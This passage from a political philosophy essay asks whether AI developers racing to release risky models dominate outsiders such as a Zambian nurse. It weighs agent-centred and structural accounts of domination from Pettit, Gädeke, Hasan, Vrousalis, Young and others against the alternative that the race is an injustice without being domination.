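A developer may also interfere with the nurse's options by adding risk to them. For Pettit, attaching a drawback to an option replaces it with a different and worse one, and a risk can do the same. Being paid through a network that may fail is worse than being paid through a reliable one. But Pettit counts two versions of an option as different only if the difference matters to the person choosing, or conventionally counts as mattering. Sending your views to a newspaper by letter or by email is normally the same option. A very small added risk might likewise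 leave the nurse's options as they were. The problem is that several developers could each add too little risk for her to mind, although she would mind the total a great deal.

Some dangers don't depend on which option a person chooses. An outbreak could reach the nurse whether she went to work or stayed at home, so the risk is not a penalty for choosing either. A republican could reply that the risk makes both options worse, and that if she dies she loses every option. This seems right, but it stretches an idea that Pettit developed for threats and locked doors.

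### People the developer has never heard of

The philosopher Gerald Gaus, a critic of republicanism, imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept a battery of nuclear missiles in working order through the 1990s as a hobby. The general never fired them, and Gaus knew nothing about him. On the republican view, the general had an unchecked power to interfere with Gaus, so Gaus should have become freer when the missiles were given up. Gaus found this absurd. He granted that he had been less safe than he thought, but denied that he had been less free.

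Frank Lovett and Christopher McCammon avoid this result by holding that domination needs a social relationship, in which people consider one another's likely behaviour when deciding what to do. This requirement would probably rule out the nurse as well. A slave may flatter his master, and Maheshwari and Nyholm regard such ingratiation as one of the burdens of a dominating risk. The nurse may have reason to fear a developer, but flattering or deferring to it would do her no good, because it doesn't know that she exists.

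Bryan thinks domination often makes people pay attention to their dominator but doesn't require it. Someone can dominate you by manipulating your options without your noticing, and if people found out about the general, they would have good reason to change their behaviour. So Bryan accepts that the general dominates everyone within reach of his missiles. He says the same of OPEC, the oil exporters' group, which could sharply raise the price of oil, and thinks Google and other multinationals have similar power.

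If that is right, a developer doesn't have to know who the nurse is. It only has to know that its model may endanger some people, just as someone who poisons a reservoir need not know who drinks from it. The developer's power also depends on how well those people are protected. Bryan notes that a country with good missile defences may be safe from the general while its neighbours are not, and uses such cases to find weak points in institutions. By the same reasoning, a payment network that kept working during an attack would reduce a developer's power over the nurse even if the developer changed nothing.

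The comparison with the general also shows a weakness in the simple answer. The general can decide whether a missile hits a city, but a developer can usually decide only whether to make a disaster more likely. Whether the disaster happens also depends on who uses the model and how it behaves. If a stranger downloaded the model and misused it, the developer could not spare the nurse. The developer's control over her risk is still a power over her, but it is much less like a master's power than the general's is.

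Knowledge plays a different part in Laborde's *Being Free, Feeling Free*, which concerns people who live in fear of rogue police officers or sexual harassers. Laborde describes republican unfreedom as subjection to a risk of arbitrary interference, and argues that diagnosing it can sometimes depend on a warranted belief about probability. In those cases the risk is that someone will interfere, whereas for the nurse, once a model has been released, the risk is itself the interference. While a developer is still deciding whether to release it, she faces both kinds of risk, since the developer may choose to put her in danger.

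### Does every driver dominate?

Anyone who drives a car puts other people at risk without asking them, and anyone who throws a frisbee in a park does the same to a very small degree. If imposing a risk is enough for domination, we all dominate one another, which is the conclusion agent-centred republicans tried hard to avoid when they discussed coalitions.

Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that ordinary driving may involve an element of domination, but that this is only a reason against driving, which the benefits usually outweigh. They think the benefits did not outweigh it in Chandler or in the infected offices. This reply does not fit well with their earlier argument in the same paper that a dominating risk is likely to be impermissible whatever its benefits. It also gives developers an easy defence, because they can promise new medicines and faster economic growth, which might well outweigh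 a modest element of domination.

Maheshwari and Nyholm's own definition gives a better answer, because it implies that people who impose risk dominate others only if they can endanger them at will and with impunity. A sober driver cannot do this, since he has a licence, follows rules that other road users can help to change, and faces a penalty if he breaks them. A drunk driver ignores these checks, so he may dominate others for a few minutes. Maheshwari and Nyholm think that two drunk drivers can even dominate each other, since each has power over the other's life, and so domination does not always require one party to be more powerful.

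On this answer, whether a developer dominates outsiders depends more on how effective the checks on it are than on how large its benefits are. Even if the nurse's clinic gains a great deal from AI, she is like someone with a generous master if both the benefits and the danger come at a company's discretion. This does not mean that every release is wrong, since a republican can think some domination is worth tolerating for a while.

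Maheshwari and Nyholm admit that domination does not explain everything that is wrong with imposing risks. Pettit's theory is about relations between adults, so it hardly applies to a parent who smokes in a small flat with the children, or to someone who plays Russian roulette on a sleeping dog. If the nurse has a baby, a hastily released model may endanger both equally, but the baby's complaint will have to be based on something other than domination.

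### Republican writing on AI companies

Republicans who write about AI have mostly focused on people who use a company's products or who are subject to decisions made with them. Hamilton discusses the algorithms behind advertising and social media. In one example, a man shopping online for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that targeted adverts won't give away the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he adjusts his behaviour to a system he doesn't control. In a more serious example, Myanmar's military used Facebook to stir up hatred against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority who had no say in the company's decision about what to allow.

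Hamilton comes closer to outsiders when he argues that quitting these platforms would not be enough, because other people's use would still influence elections and laws. He also argues that national governments are poorly placed to hold multinational companies to account, and wants supranational institutions to do it. This would matter to the nurse, but the power he describes works mainly through what people see, read and believe, whereas she is worried about what a dangerous model may do.

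*Making Sense of Digital Domination* (Maas, 2024) examines AI systems used in areas such as healthcare, finance and the courts. Citizens need these services to exercise their basic liberties, but often cannot challenge the systems or the people who build them. Maas argues that making a system explainable is not enough, since a dictator who explained all his decisions would still be a dictator. Inviting citizens to take part in the design also does little if developers can ignore them, so the law has to give citizens a way to insist that developers act on their input.

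In a longer version in the dissertation *Freedom in the Digital Age* (2025), Maas asks who is dominated, when and by whom. In the Netherlands, a system used in allocating childcare benefits was likely to flag people without Dutch nationality as fraud risks. Maas, a Dutch citizen without children, was not subject to it but might be one day. If that possibility is enough for domination, almost everyone is already dominated. If it isn't, domination starts only when the system is applied to someone, which contradicts the republican view that power can dominate people even when it is not used.

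Maas concludes that everyone in a modern digital society is dominated, and that the dominators are "potential successful innovators". Maas cites two pieces of evidence: ChatGPT, which disrupted the work of teachers and scriptwriters who had no say in its release, and an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures that asked AI labs to pause. None of the other works comes as close to discussing the AI race. But a company that nobody has founded yet cannot hold power over anyone today, so agent-centred republicans would have trouble accepting potential innovators as dominators. Maas traces the problem to an economic order in which new technology is released first and regulated later. This moves the argument away from individual companies, and so from the simple answer that each developer dominates outsiders.

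### What rivalry adds

None of this shows that the simple answer is false. If a developer knowingly adds a significant danger to the nurse's life and nobody can stop it on her behalf, the developer has a power over her that republicans have good reason to object to. It cannot excuse itself by pointing to its competitors, because Pettit measures an agent's discretion by how little difficulty or danger it faces if it interferes. Rivalry makes holding a model back expensive, but it does not make releasing one any harder.

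But suppose that five developers each release a model once their own engineers are satisfied with it. Now suppose instead that each releases three months earlier because it is afraid of the other four. Their power over the nurse is equally unchecked in both cases, yet she is in more danger in the second. A defender of the simple answer could say that fear of rivals makes each developer readier to use its power, and Pettit does allow that domination varies with how congenial an agent finds interfering. But the developers may find it no more congenial than before, since they may dislike hurrying and do it only because of what they expect from one another.

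Maheshwari and Nyholm intend their account to also cover risks that many people create through separate acts, but they develop it only for single agents, and it is not obvious how to extend it. If each developer gave a separate panel of outsiders a veto over its releases, no developer could endanger people at will. But a panel that held back its company's model might let a less careful rival take the lead, so it could reasonably approve an early release for the same reason the company's managers would have. Competition would still make all the developers hurry, even though outsiders controlled each one.

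## How practices that no one controls could dominate

Even if outsiders could veto every developer's releases, rivalry between developers could still put the nurse in Zambia in more danger. An agent-centred republican would say that this isn't domination, whatever else is wrong with it. Other philosophers think it could be, but they disagree about who or what does the dominating, and so about what the nurse could complain of, although commentators often treat them as defending a single structural view.

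### The mugger in the park

In *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, Dorothea Gädeke considers a mugger in a park who points a gun at someone and demands their valuables. Pettit counts this as domination because whatever the victim does next, they do with the mugger's permission. Gädeke asks who else in the park the mugger dominates. If he dominates only the person at gunpoint, domination starts when he interferes, and republicans must give up their main idea, that someone can dominate others without using his power over them. If he dominates everyone he could shoot, he dominates even a sunbather who hasn't noticed him, and the concept is far too broad.

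Pettit can narrow this down by requiring the mugger to be aware of the people he could shoot. Gädeke doesn't think that solves the problem, and proposes looking at what the mugger's power depends on. In a society that treats men and women as equals, a rapist may be able to overpower a woman when nobody is around, but he loses that power when someone arrives who will stop him. She calls this an opportunistic capacity. In a society that regards a woman's refusal as part of flirting, witnesses make no difference and the courts almost never convict. The rapist's capacity there is robust because it survives changes in circumstances. On her account, only robust capacities constitute domination, and they are robust because norms and practices systematically empower some people and disempower others.

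The mugger therefore dominates you only if the society around the park tolerates his mugging people like you. If it tolerates the mugging of women but not of men, he dominates the women he has noticed but none of the men, though he could shoot either. If he is a criminal whom the police haven't caught yet, he dominates nobody, however dangerous he is.

Gädeke's claim that a mugger doesn't dominate his victim in a society that pursues and punishes muggers seems counterintuitive. She agrees that the mugger wrongs the victim and limits her choices, but thinks that such a society upholds the victim's standing as an equal. Pettit would rather say that the mugger's power and power backed by social practices both dominate. Gädeke objects that this makes racism and sexism irrelevant to the diagnosis, so that a white man who mugs a Black woman in a racist and sexist society does the same thing as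 a Black woman who mugs a white man. Her objection shows that the difference between the two cases matters, but not that only one of them is domination. Pettit could say that both victims are dominated, and that the Black woman is also dominated by many other people, which catching this mugger wouldn't change.

The distinction is still useful for the race. Suppose a hacker steals a dangerous model and threatens to release it. Police in several countries would try to stop him, so he would have to avoid being found. A developer that releases a similar model can openly announce the date, and its investors and customers may reward it for being early. On Gädeke's account, the developer might dominate the nurse while the hacker does not, even if the hacker is more likely to kill her.

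### Domination with no dominator present

A robust power needs support from other people. A husband in a sexist society dominates his wife partly because neighbours, police and relatives, women among them, accept the norms that put him in charge. Gädeke follows Thomas Wartenberg in calling these people peripheral agents. They do not dominate the wife, because they don't have this power over her themselves, but her husband wouldn't have it without them. He dominates her because of his position, whether he enjoys it or hates it.

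Gädeke then considers a woman in the same society who has no husband. She works at a helpdesk for women, lives in a women's housing project and avoids relationships with men, so no particular man is in a position to interfere with her. She still sees advertisements that use women's bodies to sell cars and films that celebrate submissive women, and men in the street still comment on her looks. Men decide what her sexuality means, and she can't change that by refusing to deal with any one of them. Gädeke says the woman depends on the "impersonal, accumulated will" of everyone who keeps these norms going, and calls this systemic domination.

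Pettit thinks this woman is only at risk of domination, and that the norms dominate her at most in his derived sense. Gädeke replies that the woman already lacks standing as a "normative authority", someone who has a say in what the norms are and what they mean, and that she would lack it even if no man ever came into her life.

### The practices of the race

Gädeke writes about sexism and racism, so applying her account to competitive AI development requires identifying the practices that could dominate there. The most important is that the company that builds a model usually decides when it is safe enough to release, and regulators deal with the results afterwards. This practice is hard to change because investors and staff treat falling behind as failure, and governments regard their own developers' lead as a national asset. Together, these practices create one position for developers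 and their home governments, who decide how much risk is acceptable, and another for outsiders, who must live with that decision.

The peripheral agents would include pension funds that hold shares in developers, engineers who move to whichever company has the best model, and customers who switch to the newest model the week it comes out. None of them could endanger the nurse alone. She may also be a peripheral agent if she uses a chatbot at work, as may the electrician in Ohio if he takes a job wiring a data centre. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an older example of this double role, from the writer Václav Havel, in which a grocer in communist Czechoslovakia puts the regime's slogans in his shop window and so helps extend its power over him. In *Who Should Fight Domination?*, Gädeke assigns some responsibility for changing such a system to dominators, the dominated and peripheral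 agents.

Outsiders would have no say in what counts as acceptable risk. In the sexist society, a woman can say no, but other people decide what her "no" means. Similarly, the nurse can object to a release, but developers and their regulators decide what "safe" means, and none of them has to treat her objection as a reason to wait.

The comparison is incomplete, though, because sexist norms mark women out as people whom men may treat in certain ways, while no norm of the AI race marks out Zambians or electricians. Gädeke allows such markers to be local and even trivial. For example, a school bully might dominate children who like *Star Wars* if the other pupils and the staff go along with it. But outsiders to the AI race seem to have nothing in common except that nobody has given them a say in it.

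Gädeke's remarks on the state of nature, the imagined condition of people without law or government, suggest a way to fill the gap. She thinks domination would be everywhere in such a condition, because a lack of institutions that treat people as equals systematically empowers whoever is strongest. This lack is a social product, since people could overcome it by setting up effective institutions. Something similar holds between countries, where no institution makes an American or Chinese company answer to people in Zambia, and this favours whoever has the chips.

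She adds that we need to know how a lack of protection comes about. A poor neighbourhood that the police never enter, in a state that otherwise works well, has a different pattern of domination from a country in civil war. The electrician's situation is more like the neighbourhood's, since his government could police the developers and has instead tried to stop state legislatures from doing so. The nurse lives under no authority that could police the developers.

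This helps the argument but makes the race less central to it. Zambians had little say in decisions made in richer countries long before language models existed. If the nurse lacks standing because of that wider order, then the order dominates her, and the race is one example of that domination. Gädeke could accept this, since she thinks that several forms of domination often overlap. But ending the race would then make the nurse safer without much changing her standing. An agent-centred republican would add that "the strongest" in "empowering the strongest" are still identifiable agents, and that the missing institutions merely explain why nobody checks them.

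### Constraint without domination

Gädeke notes, in response to Pettit, that a practice can constrain people without disempowering them. Language limits what we can say and still be understood, and no one controls it, but it usually doesn't dominate anyone because every speaker takes part in interpreting and changing its rules.

We can therefore ask whether the people the race constrains can help change its rules by taking part. A leading developer can, because if it publishes a demanding safety test, its rivals may feel they have to run it too. The nurse can do nothing comparable, so for her the race resembles language less than sexist norms do for the women who live under them. That is some reason to think the race disempowers her.

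The case of the veto panels is less clear. The outsiders on those panels have authority over each release, although fear of rivals still makes them hurry. Gädeke might say that they lack authority over the competition itself, but nobody else has that authority either, so the lack of it doesn't empower some people at others' expense. It seems more natural on her account to say that the panels have ended the domination, even though the danger remains. If so, the pressure that rivalry adds isn't itself domination, even on the best-known structural view.

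Gädeke also denies that a system has any power beyond that of the people acting in it. She traces systemic domination to the daily conduct of countless peripheral agents. Each of them has at most a potential capacity to interfere with a particular person, so she doesn't call them all masters, though Frank Lovett once suggested that a structural view would have to. A critic could fairly ask who holds the power, since neither the system nor the peripheral agents do, and by definition no dominator is present.

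Her best answer is probably that systemic domination describes what the dominated person lacks, not what somebody else has. An agent-centred republican will say that this changes the subject from being under someone's power to having no standing. The disagreement is partly about a word, but the two sides would also look for different remedies, since someone may still lack standing after the courts have put a check on every company that could harm them.

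### Institutions as dominators

Unlike Gädeke, Rafeeq Hasan argues in *Republicanism and Structural Domination* (2021) that the institution of slavery itself dominates the slave, and that labour law dominates the worker. He thinks the usual two-person picture of domination misdescribes even the standard cases. If domination were only one person's unchecked power over another, a slaveholder would differ from a bandit only in his methods, and it would be incidental that the law and his neighbours recognise his authority.

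Hasan thinks domination requires that recognition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that individuals as such never dominate. On his view, a mob boss who demands protection money doesn't dominate the shopkeeper, because he claims no authority and only needs her to believe his threats. Hasan even says that slavery would have been "mere force" if nobody had ever regarded the slaveholders' power as legitimate.

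Developers have some of this authority. The law generally lets them train and sell models and keep the details secret, and most people accept that a company may decide when to launch its own product. These institutions also govern the electrician, who must respect the company's property and secrets while it decides how much danger to put him in. They have much less to do with the nurse in Zambia, because no law gives her duties to OpenAI like those a worker owes her employer under labour law. One could extend Hasan's view to the system of sovereign states. That system is an institution that claims authority, and it keeps the nurse's government out of the decision by obliging Zambia to leave the supervision of American companies to the US government.

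Agent-centred republicans would again say that institutions dominate only in a derived sense. Hasan's remark about mere force also implies that if everyone came to see the developers' power as illegitimate but did nothing about it, that power would stop being domination and become mere force. This is hard to accept, because the nurse's prospects would be unchanged and she would still have no say in them. Public acceptance may explain how a power lasts, but the loss of that acceptance doesn't by itself free anyone from the power.

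### Collective power without a common plan

Vrousalis, in *The Capitalist Cage*, thinks that people who say structures dominate confuse what makes domination possible with who does it. He illustrates his alternative with two stories about a pit. In the first, a man finds a woman who has fallen in. He could easily get her out but demands an extortionate price, as he would if she were a man. He dominates her, but the domination is not structural. In the second, someone has been pushing only women into pits, which is why the man can demand his price.

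On Vrousalis's account, structural domination always has three parts: a dominator, someone dominated, and a regulator that upholds the relation between them. The regulator may be an agent, a role or an internalised norm. He compares it to the roof of a cathedral, which enables the walls to support one another without being a wall itself. Merely causing domination to continue doesn't make someone a regulator. Their action must at least make sense as a move within the practice. If you trip over a wire and the leader of the feminist revolution dies as a result, you have helped patriarchy to survive, but tripping by accident isn't a move within the practice.

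On Vrousalis's account, many dominators can hold power together without shared plans. A prison guard, for example, may know that she shares the interests of guards in general and still have plans that clash with another guard's. He argues that capitalists have collective power over workers in the same way, without shared intentions. They also regulate one another, since firms that don't maximise profit lose business to those that do and may fail.

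The race fits this picture in one important respect, which is that a developer that releases early puts its rivals at a disadvantage if they wait, and so helps to keep them in their positions relative to outsiders. The same company can therefore dominate the nurse and also act as a regulator of other companies' domination of her. This explains what rivalry adds to her situation without attributing a will to the race.

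The account has to start, though, from a pair in which one party dominates the other. The man at the pit wants the woman's money, and capitalists want workers' labour, but developers want nothing from the nurse. Whether developers dominate her therefore depends on whether a company can dominate someone simply by imposing a risk on her. If it can, Vrousalis explains how competition makes that domination structural; otherwise, there is no domination for competition to regulate.

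Lovett and Pettit would also question whether a group has collective power if its members can't coordinate. Vrousalis has an answer for workers, because employers can get what they all want from a worker without coordinating. Each offers her similar terms, and she has to accept one of the offers. Developers don't all want some similar thing from the nurse, so it is less clear what their collective power over her would let them do.

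### Dependence and the lack of alternatives

Other critics of the labour market place less weight on what anyone wants from the dominated person. Alex Gourevitch, who revived the ideas of the labour republicans, argues that a worker with no reasonable alternative to taking a job has "many masters": all the owners of land, tools and capital. They need only defend the distribution of property that leaves her in this position, even if they intend nothing towards her in particular.

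Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, asks what makes an alternative reasonable. The philosopher G. A. Cohen held that one option is not an acceptable alternative to another if it is both worse than the other and particularly bad. Serena Olsaretti suggests that an option is unacceptable if it means sacrificing a basic need. These tests leave borderline cases, but both rule out starving as an acceptable alternative to taking a job.

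Bryan then argues that having reasonable alternatives is not enough. Suppose the state pays everyone a basic income and a worker uses hers to start a business. She no longer needs a boss, but she may still need investors, or a place in an app store that Apple or Google runs on its own terms. Cities can be in the same position. In 2017, 238 American cities competed to host Amazon's second headquarters. Their offers included billions of dollars in tax incentives and infrastructure, an exclusive airport lounge and new street names. Bryan notes that Gourevitch and Cicerchia, another radical republican, compare places courting investors to workers courting employers.

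For Bryan, these cases all involve dependence. He asks how far someone relies on other people's cooperation or permission to make a living, and how far she can force them to consider her interests when they decide whether to give it and on what terms. She can be dependent in this way without anyone being poised to interfere with her. The relation can even hold between people who have never heard of each other, which removes one of the obstacles to saying that a developer dominates the nurse.

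The nurse has no reasonable alternative to bearing the risk of the race, since she can't escape it by moving. But she depends on developers to refrain from harming her, whereas a worker depends on an employer to hire her. Everyone depends on everyone else to refrain from harming them, so this kind of dependence can't always be domination. The second half of Bryan's test has to distinguish the cases that are domination from those that aren't. Zambian law forces the nurse's neighbours to take some account of her interests, but hardly anything forces a developer in California or Beijing to do so.

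Bryan's kind of dependence may come to affect her too. If her clinic started to rely on a foreign model to read scans, it would need the provider's continued cooperation and have little influence over the terms. The contest over Amazon is a better example for the electrician. A government that hopes to attract AI companies has a reason to be lenient with them, and that leniency would weaken the protection his vote gives him without anyone interfering with his choices.

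In its agent-centred reply, *Up Close and Personal* accepts that a town which reshapes itself to please large companies is in a bad way, but argues that this is because the town is inviting a dominator in. It also argues that if defending private ownership makes someone a master, Gourevitch's list of masters should include think-tank employees who write in favour of free markets, and even workers who are ready to uphold property law. According to the paper, these people help to cause domination, and we can oppose what they do for that reason without calling them dominators.

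The same problem would be worse for the race, because most people with a pension or a phone might count as helping to sustain it. Gädeke's category of peripheral agents describes these people better than "many masters" does, because peripheral agents take part in the practice without each having power over the nurse.

### Exclusion from the decision

Iris Marion Young offered a broader idea of domination in *Justice and the Politics of Difference* (1990), well before she developed her account of structural injustice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her, dominated people live under others who "can determine without reciprocation the conditions" of their action, either directly or through the structural consequences of what those others do. Young sees thorough social and political democracy as the opposite of domination, because people are dominated when they have no part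 in decisions that shape what they can do.

Of these accounts, Young's needs the least adjustment to fit the nurse. Developers' decisions together help set the conditions of her life, while she has no part in setting theirs. On this account, it doesn't matter that the developers share no plan and have never heard of her, or that no norm singles her out. The electrician's case is again weaker, because he has a vote.

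Young's account also fits many other cases, which is a difficulty for it. When the American central bank raises interest rates, borrowing may become more expensive in Zambia, and the nurse has no vote on that either. Tastes in clothing in rich countries can decide whether a cotton farmer makes a living. If all of this is domination, then domination is a normal result of living in a connected world. Agent-centred republicans will say that Young has described a shortage of democracy, which they consider a serious problem but a different one from domination.

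One could limit her idea to decisions with very high stakes, such as those that might kill many people. It would then cover the AI race but not fashion. But whether a practice counted as domination would then depend mostly on the size of the danger, although domination is supposed to be distinct from harm.

### Inferior to nobody in particular

Niko Kolodny, whose criticism Pettit answered in 2026, thinks that we should replace the complaint about domination with one about inferiority, being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. He has two main reasons for thinking that the republican idea of domination covers too much. It is "Will Universal", because exposure to any unchecked will counts, and "Possibilist", because it is enough that someone could interfere, even if everyone knows he never will. Icardi uses Gädeke's work to answer Kolodny in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural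 Domination* (2025).

Icardi replies that both criticisms apply to Pettit but not to Gädeke. On Gädeke's account, a stranger's ability to attack you dominates you only if it rests on a lasting inequality of power. This also gives a natural answer to Simpson's example of the Dalit at the village well. If the villagers really have given up caste, nothing singles him out any longer, and the possibility of their ganging up on him is only an opportunistic threat. Simpson could point out that the man's freedom still depends on what his neighbours believe. That seems true, and Gädeke can hardly deny it, since on her view norms exist only as long as people maintain them.

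Icardi then uses the argument against Kolodny, who holds that one can be inferior only to another individual and that the two must stand in some real relationship. An unemployed person has no boss, so there is no particular person she is inferior to, but she does seem to be low in a hierarchy and to have a complaint about it. Kolodny might say that other people hold her in lower regard. Icardi doubts that low regard would be much of a complaint without an inequality of power, and thinks that Gädeke's systemic domination captures the problem better.

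On Kolodny's view, the nurse would have a weak complaint. According to Pettit, Kolodny thinks it "a kind of category mistake" to rank a person beneath a collective body, so the nurse cannot be inferior to a company, and she has no dealings with the people who run the companies. Icardi's argument removes these obstacles, but another remains. The unemployed person and the employers who might hire her live in the same society, and its norms rank them both. It is doubtful that the nurse and an executive in San Francisco share a society in that sense. If they do not, she may be unprotected without being anyone's inferior.

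### When developers are in danger too

A large enough catastrophe would also kill the people who caused it and their families. If everyone faces the same danger, it is not obvious how facing it could lower anyone's standing.

Philosophers have discussed a simpler version of this problem. Andreas Schmidt imagines two equally skilled gunslingers in a lawless place, and says they dominate each other because each could kill the other at any moment. Callum Zavos MacRae disagrees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of his reply, each gunslinger depends on the other's arbitrary will, but neither has the lower status that slaves and subjects have always complained about. If MacRae is right, a danger that outsiders share equally with developers can't by itself amount to domination. Gädeke's account suggests the same conclusion, because the men in the park can be shot as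 easily as the women.

The inequality must therefore be in who decides. A ship's captain may drown with his passengers, but he still chooses the course, and if he answers to nobody, they are in his power. Sharing their danger gives him a motive to be careful, but republicans don't count a motive as a check. The motive is also weaker than it looks, since he may be paid for arriving early. Similarly, developers would gain far more than the nurse if a risky release went well, so the gamble may make sense for them but not for her. Lesser disasters would also harm them unequally. If a payment network failed for a month, an executive could probably live on other assets, while the nurse might not be able to buy food.

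Exposure to catastrophe is a sign of lost standing when the people who create the danger don't have to listen to those who bear it, but exposure alone is not a loss of standing. The loss is also narrower than in Gädeke's examples. Sexist norms affect a woman at work and in the street, whereas the nurse may go for weeks without the race touching her life, and her patients and colleagues may treat her with great respect. An agent-centred republican would also ask why we should speak of standing when we could just say that the captain has unchecked power over the passengers. This is a fair question about one captain, but it has less force if the combined wake of a dozen ships threatens a village on the shore, and each captain could truthfully say that the village would be no safer if he alone slowed down.

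### Are the racers dominated?

Developers themselves often seem to be under the power of the race. William Clare Roberts finds a similar thought in Marx, for whom market forces dominate because producers must make whatever is most profitable or go out of business, whatever they think best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a producer who challenges its rivals with a better or cheaper product also keeps the market going. Similarly, a developer that joins the race to make it more careful becomes one more rival for the others to fear.

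If the pressure left developers no choice, it would be hard to say that they dominate anyone. *Up Close and Personal* examines Michael Thompson's version of this argument, which concerns a factory owner who sacks the workforce and moves production abroad. Thompson holds that the logic of the economy forces the owner to move, so the workers depend less on the owner than on the system. The paper rejects this for two reasons. Even an owner who must maximise profits remains free in matters that don't affect profits, such as whether to harass the staff. More importantly, a choice is involuntary only if the alternatives are unacceptable, and losing one's edge in a market is not unacceptable in the way that starving or being shot is.

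By this standard, the race doesn't force companies to take part. A company that delays a release may lose customers and some of its best engineers, or even fail, but its managers and investors would still have decent lives. The case of states is less clear, because a government with good reason to believe that falling behind would lead to conquest might have no acceptable alternative to racing. Some US politicians have expressed a fear of losing market share to China, but that isn't a good reason to expect conquest.

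Vrousalis similarly argues that the constraints on people who hold power within a structure, such as slaveholders and prison guards, don't make them unfree, because those constraints are part of what gives them power over slaves and prisoners. In *Capitalism, Class Conflict, and Domination*, Arnold goes further and argues that market pressure makes capitalists' power over workers arbitrary, because the need to maximise profits often forces them to use it against the workers' interests. He uses "arbitrary" in an older republican sense, for power that doesn't track the interests of the people under it.

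If we apply Arnold's reasoning to the race, a developer that blames pressure from its rivals is admitting that it can't take proper account of the nurse. On a strict agent-centred view, the same pressure would be a defence, but only if it left the developer with no real choice, and companies apparently do have one.

Some racers may be dominated in other ways. Gädeke notes that a mugger may himself be dominated, on racial grounds for example, and that a person can have power in one respect and lack it in another. Moonshot depends on chips that the US government can cut off, and it has no formal say in that government's decisions. But the dominator in that case, if there is one, is a government. Within the race itself, the leading companies have a power that outsiders lack, because their actions help determine how everyone competes.

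On a structural view, the race can dominate outsiders even if developers could do otherwise. The claim that no developer could do otherwise seems false, and it would undercut the charge that each developer dominates outsiders. Gädeke could grant that every company is free to slow down and still say that the nurse has no standing in the practices that put a company at such a disadvantage if it does.

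## The view that the race is unjust or dangerous but does not dominate

People can have a serious complaint about how the world works without being in anyone's power. Someone who takes this view of the AI race can agree that the nurse in Zambia has no say over the danger she lives with, and even that this is an injustice. But they would deny that anyone has the kind of power over her that a master has over a slave, so they would say "domination" misdescribes her complaint.

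### Nobody to shoot

Clarissa Hayward and Steven Lukes argue at length in *Nobody to Shoot?* about whether power always belongs to someone, and they end with a scene from John Steinbeck's novel *The Grapes of Wrath*. A tenant farmer threatens to shoot the man who has come to knock down his house with a tractor. The driver says the farmer would be killing the wrong man and that "maybe there's nobody to shoot," because the bank gave the order, and the bank has its own orders from the East to make the land pay.

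Their main example is housing in older American cities, where poor and Black families have trouble finding decent homes they can afford. Lukes says we look for the powerful partly because we want to know whom to hold responsible. A landlord who turns away Black tenants has power over them. So does an official who could improve the supply of housing but doesn't, even if she means no harm and has never thought of it as a problem. His test is whether identifiable people or organisations, "separately or together", could make a difference by acting or not acting. To the extent that bad housing results from many people pursuing their own interests without coordination, he thinks the explanation is structure, not power.

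Hayward replies that looking for a culprit misses constraints that people could change. In the twentieth century, factories left the older cities, and white middle-class families moved to the suburbs for ordinary reasons such as lower taxes and better services. Nobody coordinated this, but it shrank the cities' tax base just as many Black Americans were arriving from the South. It wasn't inevitable either, because the law encouraged it. American towns can set their own land-use rules and spend their taxes on their own residents, which gives people who can afford it a reason to leave a city's problems behind. Legislators could change that arrangement without first finding someone to blame.

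Hayward adds that even the people we would blame are often under pressure. A suburban official who keeps out blocks of flats has to compete with neighbouring towns for businesses and wealthy residents, and she answers to voters who already own homes there, so replacing her might change little. Hayward therefore wants students of power to look for constraints on freedom that are "significant, inegalitarian, and remediable", whoever caused them, and she is willing to call such constraints domination.

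Lukes agrees that such constraints matter, but doesn't see why we must call them power before we can study or change them. He also worries that talk of structure gives powerful people an excuse. When Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, for example, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld said that the Constitution made state and local officials the first responders. A Michigan sheriff sent help even though his governor had asked him to wait for a formal request. Hayward concedes this danger but thinks Lukes's view carries another. If only culprits count, everyone else who keeps a harmful arrangement going can say nothing is wrong with it because no bad person designed it.

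Someone who denies that the AI race dominates can cite Lukes's point that a constraint may deserve attention without being a case of power. By Lukes's own test, however, the race may well involve power. Lovett and Pettit would ask whether developers who all wanted to slow down would know that they agreed and see a way to act on it. Lukes asks only whether they could realistically make a significant difference, alone or in alliance, and he applies the same test to officials who did not cause a problem but could help solve it. On his view, a government that could cut the nurse's danger by a third would be powerful even if it could not end the race.

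### Sandy's search for a flat

If the nurse's complaint isn't about power, it needs some other basis, and the obvious candidate is Iris Marion Young's idea of structural injustice. *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young 2003) explains the idea through Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A property company buys the run-down city building where she rents and plans to convert it into flats for sale. She already spends more than three hours a day on buses, so she looks for a flat closer to work. An agent goes out of his way to help, but the few flats near the mall are too expensive, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years.

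In the end she uses her savings as the down payment on a car and finds a one-bedroom flat forty-five minutes' drive from the mall. She would sleep in the living room. Then she learns that she must put down three months' rent as a deposit, as landlords usually require. She no longer has the money, and she may become homeless.

Young thinks Sandy suffers an injustice although she has done nothing wrong and no one has singled her out for bad treatment. Anyone could predict that a city with a healthy market economy and no large-scale non-profit housing would have too few decent, cheap homes, so her situation isn't bad luck like being struck by lightning. The shortage comes from the normal actions of renters, buyers, lenders, planners and many others. Some people who buy converted flats may realise they are helping to push out tenants like Sandy, but no one can say that their purchases made her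 landlord sell.

Jude Browne, in a chapter of *What Is Structural Injustice?* (Browne and McKeown, 2024), suggests that this difficulty of tracing harm to particular people could be the defining feature of structural injustice. She also thinks a structural injustice can turn into one with someone at fault. That could easily happen in the AI race. At present the nurse can't say how much of her danger comes from any one company's haste. If investigators traced a failed payment network to a model that its developer had rushed out, she would have an ordinary complaint against that developer.

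Sandy, however, is about to lose her home, while the nurse may never be harmed. Jonathan Wolff's account, in a chapter of the same book, can still cover the nurse because it counts the risk of harm. For Wolff, a structural injustice requires a social structure, something that keeps it in place, a significant harm or risk of harm to a group, and an identifiable reason for thinking the harm unjust. Without such a reason, he calls it only structural harm, which is unfortunate but not unjust. The race has a structure, fear of losing ground keeps it in place, and outsiders bear a risk, so anyone who calls it dangerous but not unjust is claiming that there is no identifiable reason for thinking the harm unjust.

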